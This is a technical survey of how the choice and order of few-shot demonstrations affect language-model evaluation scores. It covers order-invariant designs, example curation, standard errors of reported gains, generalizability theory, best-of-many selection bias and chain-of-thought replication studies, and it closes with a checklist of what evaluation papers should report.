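Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, make the general point that a model with a constant output ignores order perfectly and provides no information. They argue that a good design must also let the examples inform one another, without letting the model see an example's answer while predicting it. Their method, InvICL, puts two copies of every example in the prompt:

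1. The model processes each first copy on its own, numbering its positions as if it were the only example.
2. Each second copy draws on the first copies of all the other examples, but not on its own first copy.
3. The test question draws on all the second copies.

The order of the examples does not affect the calculation in this design. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to work with it, with four earlier designs that also ignore order, and with ordinary left-to-right processing. The table gives average scores with eight examples.

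| Design | All test tasks | Tasks from new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left to right | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |
| SAICL | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Prefix | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| PCW | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| BatchICL | 30.7 | 29.3 |

The last five designs are all meant to have zero permutational variance, yet their scores on all test tasks range from 30.7 to 42.4. Four of the five scored lower on average than the ordinary design, which changed a quarter of its answers when the examples were reordered. InvICL's lead of half a point on all tasks is within the margin of error, but its lead on new domains is larger.

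Cheng, Zhang and Qiu found the same trade-off in models that process images. They gave the reorderable parts of a prompt the same position numbers and stopped the model from using one part when processing another. This made the models much less sensitive to order but lowered their average accuracy. They recovered accuracy by training each modified model to match the original's answer probabilities.

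When a design guarantees zero permutational variance, measuring zero confirms only that the software works. The guarantee does not cover selectional variance, and a poor set of examples will give the same poor accuracy in every order.

### Training against the worst ordering

*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) kept the ordinary left-to-right design and changed the training. A second, smaller network learns to order the examples in each training question so as to increase the main model's loss, while the main model learns to reduce its loss on those orders. The researchers discard the smaller network after training, so using the model takes no more computation than before.

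They trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, with 100 questions each. The scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning, average | Ordinary, worst | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

The worst-case score uses the worst ordering for each question separately, which makes it much harsher than the accuracy of the worst single prompt. Model C in the table of invented models would score 0% on this measure, although each of its orderings is 80% accurate. A user who keeps one ordering for all questions would therefore score higher than 30.6. The worst-case score also falls as examples are added, partly because the worst is chosen from more orderings (24 with four examples, but only two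 with two).

With four examples, PEARL raised the worst-case score by 9.0 points and the average by 3.4, so some of the worst-case improvement comes from the model being better overall. The gap between the average and the worst case shrank from 29.1 points to 23.5, which is still large. Randomly shuffling the examples during training hardly helped, giving an average of 57.7 and a worst case of 31.8.

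PEARL's results are good evidence that training can reduce the effect of order on tasks outside the training data, and that this need not lower average performance. They are of little use to someone who uses a model through an API and cannot retrain it. They also don't include the standard deviation across fixed orderings, so they don't show how much permutational variance changed.

### Curated pools of examples

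Chang and Jia kept the same model and changed the pool of examples. They began with 1,000 labelled examples and tested many random prompts built from them on a small development set. They scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it. They then kept the 20 highest-scoring examples, balanced across the labels, and drew new prompts at random from these. A second method, which fitted a linear model to predict the effect of each example at each position in the prompt, gave similar results for GPT-J.

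The table shows GPT-J's mean accuracy over 50 prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets, followed by the accuracy of the worst prompt. In the Subj task, the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective. The prompts differ in both the choice and order of examples, so the standard deviation includes both effects.

| Task | Whole pool | Whole pool, calibrated | Best 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
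| SST-2 | 77.8 (11.2), worst 50.8 | 75.5 (9.5), worst 53.6 | 86.7 (5.9), worst 68.2 |
| BoolQ | 61.0 (3.8), worst 49.7 | 61.2 (3.9), worst 50.4 | 65.1 (1.6), worst 61.1 |
| Subj | 59.8 (8.3), worst 50.1 | 70.4 (7.7), worst 55.7 | 70.5 (10.4), worst 50.2 |
| Scicite | 43.8 (7.2), worst 33.6 | 35.4 (2.6), worst 32.8 | 52.3 (4.4), worst 42.0 |
| AG News | 83.5 (3.8), worst 70.4 | 85.2 (2.7), worst 78.0 | 87.3 (2.6), worst 70.5 |

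On SST-2, BoolQ and Scicite, the curated pool improved the mean, the standard deviation and the worst case. On Subj, it raised the mean by almost 11 points and the standard deviation by 2, but the worst prompt still did no better than guessing. On AG News, the standard deviation fell but the worst prompt did not improve. Choosing the option with the lowest standard deviation for each task would select the calibrated whole pool for Scicite, even though it has the lowest mean and the lowest worst case of the three options.

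Chang and Jia tested whether a pool of 20 lowers the variance simply because different prompts share more of their examples. With 20 examples chosen at random, the standard deviation on SST-2 was 11.4 points, about the same as for the whole pool, so the improvement came from which examples they kept. The labels of these examples did not have to be correct. In another experiment, the researchers paired each text with every possible label and selected from those pairs. Mean accuracy over the five tasks was 71.3%, compared with 65.2% for the whole pool with correct labels.

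The lower variance is specific to the 20 examples and these models. It doesn't show that GPT-J has become less sensitive to examples in general, and a user with a different pool would have to repeat the selection. Curation also still requires testing many prompts beforehand, because the scores depend on those tests.

### Who benefits from low variance?

Low variance is still useful to a user who will write one prompt and has no labelled data to test it on. In an invented example, method X has a mean accuracy of 78% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and method Y has a mean of 76% with a standard deviation of 2. If accuracies follow a bell curve and the user needs at least 70%, a single random prompt falls short 16% of the time with X and about 0.1% of the time with Y, so Y may be the better choice despite its lower mean.

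A user who can test prompts should often prefer X instead. The best of ten random prompts scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 90% with X and 79% with Y if the user had enough test questions to identify the best prompt reliably. With a small test, item-level noise would make the choice less reliable and reduce the advantage of X.

Low permutational variance matters most when the user doesn't control the order, for instance when a program retrieves the examples and inserts them in the order it finds them. *PEARL* also considers a malicious user who reorders the examples to make the model fail. This attack is hard to detect because the examples are unchanged. With the worst ordering for each question, Llama-3-8B lost at least half of its average score on more than 50% of the questions in one dataset and more than 80% in another. A small standard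 deviation across random orderings would be little protection against this attack, because the attacker can choose a different ordering for every question.

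## When does a reported gain survive new examples and new orders?

A reported gain is likely to survive new examples and orders if it is large compared with its own standard error. The variance of each method alone isn't enough to judge this. A three-point gain can be reliable even when both methods vary widely, provided the same draws help or hurt both of them. Low variance doesn't guarantee a reliable gain either, since a half-point difference between two steady methods can be due to chance.

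### The standard error of a gain

Suppose a baseline and a new method both have a standard deviation of 6 points across draws, and the new method scores 3 points higher (invented figures). Let s_A and s_B be the two standard deviations, m the number of draws for each method, and r the correlation between their accuracies across draws. The standard error of the gain is

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) ÷ m)

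With one independent draw per method, m is 1 and r is 0, so the standard error is √72, or 8.5 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a method no better than the baseline will lead it by 3 points or more 36% of the time. Sixteen independent draws per method reduce the standard error to 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points, so the new method could still be slightly worse than the baseline.

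A paired comparison is much more precise. The researcher tests both methods with the same 16 demonstration sets in the same orders, so a lucky draw helps both. If the two methods' accuracies have a correlation of 0.8 across draws, the standard error falls to 0.95 points and the interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0. Without pairing, the same precision would take 80 draws per method. The researcher can find the standard error without calculating the correlation, by subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the new method's in each draw, taking the standard deviation of the 16 differences and dividing it by √16.

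Pairing helps more when the two methods' scores rise and fall together across draws, as they probably do for two instructions placed above the same examples. If the correlation r were only 0.5, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Pairing is impossible when a paper copies its baseline score from earlier work that used other examples. The formula still works with r set to 0, but only if the earlier paper reported a standard deviation.

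A reliable average gain can also fail for an individual user. In the paired example, the differences have a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 3.8. If the true mean and standard deviation match these, the baseline will score higher in about 21% of draws.

### Uncertainty from the test questions

Results from sixteen draws on the same 500 questions all reflect any peculiarities of those questions. If the claim is about the task in general, the standard error has to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which more draws cannot remove. Miller and Wang both recommend the paired test described earlier, which here uses the difference between the two methods on each question.

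With several draws, the researcher first averages each question's difference over the draws. Suppose the new method always answers correctly on 6% of the questions that the baseline always gets wrong, always fails on another 3% that the baseline gets right, and otherwise matches it. The gain is 3 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 30 points across questions. Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Combining this with the 0.95 points from the draws gives

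√(0.95² + 1.33²) ≈ 1.6 points

The 95% interval now runs from about −0.2 to 6.2. This is slightly too wide, because adding the two variances counts some item-level noise twice. Still, the evidence for the gain is clearly weaker than it appeared from the draws alone. With 2,000 questions, the combined standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the interval would exclude zero.

Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A researcher who treats 16 orders of one demonstration set as 16 independent draws makes the same kind of mistake, because all 16 share that set's strengths and weaknesses.

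Papers often compare more than two methods. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach with a mixed-effects model, which jointly estimates the differences between several language models and the variation between groups of questions. The mixed-effects model could also compare several prompting methods. It assumes that any two questions in a group are equally related, which may be wrong if its standard errors differ from Miller's.

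### How to spend a fixed number of draws

Suppose a researcher can afford 16 draws. If they test a demonstration sets in b orders each, the standard error of a method's mean accuracy is

√(set component ÷ a + order component ÷ (a × b))

The order component here is the average variance from reordering a given set of examples, including any interaction between choice and order. The table uses approximate components from Ajith and colleagues' results, which are 8.5 and 36 squared points for AG News and 62 and 3.5 for CosmosQA.

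| Design | AG News | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sets, 1 order each | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 8 sets, 2 orders each | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 sets, 4 orders each | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 set, 16 orders | 3.3 | 7.9 |

Using a new set of examples for every draw gives the smallest standard error on both tasks, even on AG News, where order matters much more than choice. Each new set in a random order samples the effects of both choice and order, while reordering an old set samples only the effect of order. Extra orders can't reduce the error from the choice of examples, because that part of the variance is divided only by the number of sets.

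A study that uses only one set of examples can also look far more precise than it is. On CosmosQA, scores from 16 orders of one set would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Dividing by √16 gives a standard error of 0.5 points, but the true standard error is 7.9 points.

Testing some sets in more than one order can still be useful. With one order per set, a researcher can estimate the total variance but can't separate its set and order components. Testing eight sets in two orders each allows that separation and, on AG News, loses almost no precision. Reordering demonstrations also costs nothing, whereas good new ones may be expensive, for instance if an expert has to write each solution.

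The same formula applies to a gain, using the variance components of the paired differences. These components can be much smaller than those for either method alone, and the relative contributions of example choice and order may differ.

The number of questions matters too, because each draw has to run on the whole test. In the paired example above, 8,000 answers per method allow 16 draws on 500 questions or eight draws on 1,000, and either gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Four draws on 2,000 questions, or 32 draws on 250, would give 2.0. Item-level noise depends only on the total number of answers, so it is the same in all four designs.

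### Generalizability theory

These calculations are a simple case of generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing. The first stage, called a G-study, measures how much each condition, such as the question or the rater, adds to the variance of the scores. The second stage, called a D-study, uses those amounts to predict the standard error of other designs, as in the table above.

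In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this to language models. The formula has a term for each source of variation. A simplified version for one model at one temperature, with N questions, V prompt wordings and R repeated runs, is

variance of the mean score = σ²_question ÷ N + σ²_wording ÷ V + σ²_question×wording ÷ (N × V) + σ²_run ÷ (N × V × R)

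Repeated runs reduce only the last term, which is usually small already because the number of questions also divides it.

The MMLU experiment used 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions on the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, while wording accounted for 2.7%. Messing then compared three ways of using a limited number of model calls. The first ran every question three times with one wording, and its error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a plan based on the D-study. The second ran each question once, which worked well until no new questions were left. The D-study plan also began by adding questions, but then added wordings, and when many calls were available its error was about half that of the second approach.

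Messing varied the wording and not the demonstrations, so these results do not show how many demonstration sets to test. The priorities could be quite different for demonstrations. At 72% accuracy, sampling 500 questions adds about 4 squared percentage points to the variance of one score. Drawing a single demonstration set on AG News adds about 44 in the older models that Ajith and colleagues tested, so extra draws would help more than extra questions. Li and colleagues found standard deviations of two points in newer models, which would make the two contributions about equal.

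A researcher also has to decide which conditions count as interchangeable. Messing left out a fifth wording that didn't ask for an answer letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before the answer. If those responses had counted as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. Researchers studying few-shot prompting face a similar choice about demonstration sets whose examples all have the same label. Excluding these sets will probably reduce selectional variance, but the result then applies only to users who balance their labels.

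The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses simulated ratings of learners' writing to show how little repeated runs can add. Its generalizability coefficient is 1 when a design ranks the pieces of writing perfectly and 0 when the ranking is pure noise. One prompt with one model scored 0.74, and running it five times raised this only to 0.78. Two prompts with two models scored 0.88 with four calls. Estimates of the variance components can be very imprecise, though. With only three models, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. A D-study based on three or four demonstration sets would have the same problem.

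### The best of many prompts

The draws so far have been random, but many papers try several prompts and report the best one. If 16 draws are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will, on average, be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 6 points, a method that does nothing would appear to gain 10.6 points over a typical draw. Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, the apparent gain would be 3.5 points.

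The chosen prompt may keep some of this advantage on new questions. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points and half of the variance is item-level noise. The prompt would then keep about half of its 3.5-point lead, because its examples work better than average with this model. But if a user replaced the examples with a new random set, the expected lead would be zero. Testing the method therefore requires new draws of examples, since new questions test only the chosen prompt.

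*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) re-examines EmotionPrompt, a method that adds phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts. EmotionPrompt's reported relative improvement of 115% relied on picking the best of 11 phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original results over all the phrases, the improvement was 4.4% on the same group of tasks and 2.6% over all the benchmarks. In their own tests on six models, with a randomly chosen phrase for each question, accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant.

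Selection can even make random guessing look like a skill. On 100 questions with two possible answers, one random guesser scores 50% on average, but the best of ten scores 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n questions right, the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

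(1 ÷ n) × the sum over k from 0 to n of k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

One study tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, using one, two or four demonstrations and at most 200 questions per task. For each combination of model, task and number of demonstrations, it tried 200 prompts with different demonstrations and kept the best. The best prompt beat the usual random-guessing baseline in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the best of 200 random guessers.

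The problem was less common in published results that Yauney and Mimno reanalysed. In one set of experiments with ten wordings per task, 3.3% of the results above the usual baseline failed the stronger one. In another, with 320 formats and tests of 1,000 questions, 9.8% failed it. The 22% figure is therefore specific to small tests and weak models, which the researchers had compressed to make the setting harder.

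The stronger baseline also has drawbacks. When Yauney and Mimno used both baselines to predict whether the chosen prompt would beat guessing on new questions, the usual baseline was right 82% of the time and the stronger one 79%. The stronger one gave fewer false alarms but missed more prompts that did beat guessing. The stronger baseline also tests only whether a prompt is better than guessing. To test a gain over another method, the researcher should give that method the same number of attempts and score the best prompt from each on new questions.

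Papers rarely give readers enough information to correct for selection. Yauney and Mimno looked at a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from one 2023 conference. Six used more than one prompt, three of these reported the best score, and only one of the three stated how many times it had used the validation data.

### Selection with only a few labelled examples

Choosing the best prompt reliably takes labelled data, which few-shot prompting is not supposed to need. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well a researcher can choose a prompt using only the examples in it. They gave nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, five examples for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind of fact had about 12 candidate prompts, which differed in wording.

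Perez and colleagues used two selection rules. Cross-validation leaves out each of the five examples in turn, puts the other four in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives to the left-out example's answer. Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. They averaged both measures over all 120 orders so that a lucky order wouldn't decide the result.

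The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most of the models, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of picking a better-than-average prompt. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement. The gap to the best prompt is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers identified that prompt by its score on the test questions, and part of a top score is luck. That does not affect the comparison with the average prompt.

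A few-shot method can appear better than another because its settings were chosen using extra labelled data. ADAPET, a way of fine-tuning a model on 32 examples, had a published average of 77.3 on a set of eight language tasks, compared with 76.8 for an earlier method called iPET. ADAPET's developers had used extra labelled data to choose some of the training settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of these settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples instead, the average fell to 73.0. This drop was much larger than ADAPET's half-point lead, but they did not retest iPET in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that iPET is better.

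### Chain-of-thought prompting

Gains from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning as well as answers, have faced more checks than most. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the gain depended on their particular examples. Two other members of the team wrote new solutions to the same problems, and the original writer wrote a more concise version. They also drew three random sets of eight problems from GSM8K's training data, which came with solutions by other people. They tested every version in five random orders.

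The table gives some of the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Each entry is the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation over the five orders in brackets. In the coin task, the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5 (0.4) | 49.0 (2.1) |
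| Original solutions | 14.3 (0.4) | 99.6 (0.3) |
| Second writer | 15.5 (0.6) | 77.5 (7.9) |
| Third writer | 17.6 (1.0) | 71.4 (11.1) |
| Concise solutions | 11.1 (0.3) | – |
| Three random sets | 12.6–12.7 (0.5–0.7) | – |

Every version with reasoning beat the baseline on both tasks. The smallest gain on GSM8K was 4.6 points. Its standard error is about 0.2 points from the order of the examples and about 1.1 points from the sample of 1,319 test questions, even without pairing results by question, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the coin task, the gain ranged from 22 to 51 points depending on who wrote the reasoning, so the evidence strongly supports a gain but doesn't establish its size.

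Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompts with several sets of problems, but the published baseline uses only one set, in five orders. A different set might have raised the baseline above 6.5%. The baseline would have needed a much higher score to overturn the result, so relying on one set matters less on GSM8K than it would for a gain of one or two points.

There is less evidence for other models. Because LaMDA's results varied little between orders, Wei and colleagues saved computation by testing the others in a single order. On GSM8K, PaLM, a larger Google model, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, which is far too much for a lucky order to explain. On ASDiv, another set of mathematics problems, PaLM rose only from 72.1% to 73.9% and GPT-3 from 70.3% to 71.3%. One result for each prompting method isn't enough to separate gains that small from chance. LaMDA's small standard deviations on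 GSM8K are also a poor guide to how much the other models would vary, because LaMDA's accuracy was only 6.5%, which left little room for variation.

The gain did not extend to every model and task. The same prompts that improved PaLM's accuracy on CSQA, a test of common sense, lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%. LaMDA did worse on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test that the robustness checks did not include.

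Later studies mostly found smaller gains in newer models. Vaugrante and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions without demonstrations. Earlier work had reported an average improvement of about 36% from this technique. Across 750 questions and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the average change was 0%. With 150 questions per benchmark, a single comparison could easily have missed a gain of five points, but the overall average is much more precise.

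Newer models often reason without being asked, so the method has less to add. GPT-4o's answers already averaged 531 characters without the extra sentence, and 931 with it. These results therefore do not contradict Wei and colleagues' findings for older models, which learned to write out their reasoning from the demonstrations.

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about worked examples in mathematics, once they had corrected the scoring. However, they reported no standard deviations, arguing that always picking the most likely word makes the results deterministic. That fixes the answer to a given prompt, but a different set of eight examples could still give a different score. They also dismissed gains of around 0.2 points as variance without measuring it, which is a reasonable guess because the standard error from GSM8K's questions alone is probably larger than that.

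### What new draws cannot reveal

Taking more draws makes a comparison more precise but does not make it fair. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in 29 open models, using 24 random templates that varied the wording and format. The models' gains were highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.95 to 0.99 on the three main benchmarks, where 1 would mean that all the differences between models persist across templates.

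The gains still depended on how the researchers obtained the answer without chain-of-thought. In one baseline, they asked the model for only its final answer. Many models wrote out their working anyway, so this baseline already included part of the benefit. In the other baseline, the researchers began the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens. The most accurate model in the study, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines also reversed which model gained more.

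Ariel and colleagues found that the direction of a few-shot effect can depend on the baseline. Five demonstrations with answers but no reasoning lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points compared with the first baseline and raised it by 2.9 points compared with the second. The demonstrations nearly stopped the models from reasoning on their own, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. Testing more demonstration sets would not show which comparison is more useful. Ariel and colleagues argue that this depends on how people will use the model.

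A gain can also be repeatable because of a fault in the data. If the pool contains near copies of the test questions, a method that selects similar examples will find them, while random selection usually won't. The method will score higher across repeated draws without being any better on new questions. If the model saw the test questions during training, it may answer them correctly whatever the prompt contains, which could hide a real gain.

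Demonstration sets drawn from one pool share that pool's faults. If all the film reviews come from one website, or one person labelled them carelessly, even a thousand sets will not show how the method performs with better data. Wei and colleagues used problems and solutions from a separate source, which was a stronger test than reordering their own.

Rating systems have the same limitation. The simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* included a deliberate bias towards longer answers. The ratings were consistent and agreed well with human ratings, and the bias appeared only when the tutorial tested directly for the effect of length.

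Testing new examples and orders on one model and task also can't show whether a gain will occur on other models or tasks. Ajith and colleagues compared ways of writing instructions and found that the best one changed from task to task, which is a reason to test several tasks. If the claim is about tasks in general, the standard error should then include the variation between tasks.

### When the method chooses its own examples

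Replacing the demonstrations at random makes sense when the method writes the instruction, but when the method chooses the demonstrations, replacing them discards its choices. In that case, the researcher should redraw the data the method works from and run the whole method again.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, describe a method of this kind. For each test question, it finds 30 candidates among the labelled examples that most resemble the question. It then ranks them by how predictable they make the question's text to the model. If H(c, x) is the model's total uncertainty about the examples c followed by the question x, and H(c) its uncertainty about the examples alone, the method prefers the lowest value of

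H(c, x) − H(c)

Over seven classification tasks with Llama-2-7B, the method averaged 77.9%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method and 71.2% for random examples. Peng and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, but new seeds may change very little for a method like this. If the pool stays the same and the search always returns the nearest matches, every run will use the same examples. A standard deviation near zero would then not show how the method performs with another pool.

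A better test would draw several pools, say 16 random samples of 1,000 labelled examples, and run both methods on each. The comparison would then pair results by pool instead of by demonstration set. Pools drawn from a limited stock of examples overlap, which makes the results look steadier than they would be with new data.

The average gain of 1.2 points over the best earlier method also varies across the seven tasks, from −0.3 to 4.6. More than half of the total comes from one task, Subj, and without it the average gain would be 0.6 points. If the seven tasks were a random sample, the standard error of the average gain would be about 0.65 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the method would beat the earlier one on a new task.

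What to redraw depends on what the method does:

| The method | Redraw | Keep the same for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an instruction | The instruction, by running the method again, and the demonstration sets and orders | The sets and orders in each draw |
| Chooses one set for the whole task | The pool, and any labelled data used for the choice | The pool and the number of labelled examples |
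| Chooses examples for each question | The pool | The pool and the number of demonstrations |
| Searches for a good order | The demonstration set and the questions used in the search | The set and the number of orders tried |

If the method also sets the order of the examples, the researcher should keep that order because it is part of the method. Otherwise, the researcher should shuffle the chosen examples in each run.

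Peng and colleagues also found that the best demonstrations differed between models. One random selection beat another with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but lost to it with the 13-billion version. A researcher who moves to a new model therefore has to run the selection again before measuring the gain.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge most gains from the following information:

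- The gain itself, with its standard error or 95% interval, and whether this covers new draws, new test questions or both.
- The number of demonstration sets, the number of orders per set, and whether both methods used the same ones. Publishing the accuracy of every draw lets readers calculate the rest.
- The number of test questions, and the number of groups if the questions are related.
- How many prompts the researchers tried for each method, including the baseline, and how they chose among them.
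- All the labelled examples used for any decision, as Perez and colleagues recommend, and not just those in the final prompt.
- The number of times the researchers used the test questions before settling on the result.
- The exact baseline prompt and scoring rule, and how often the model wrote out reasoning when asked for only an answer.
- The source of the pool, and any check for overlap with the test questions.
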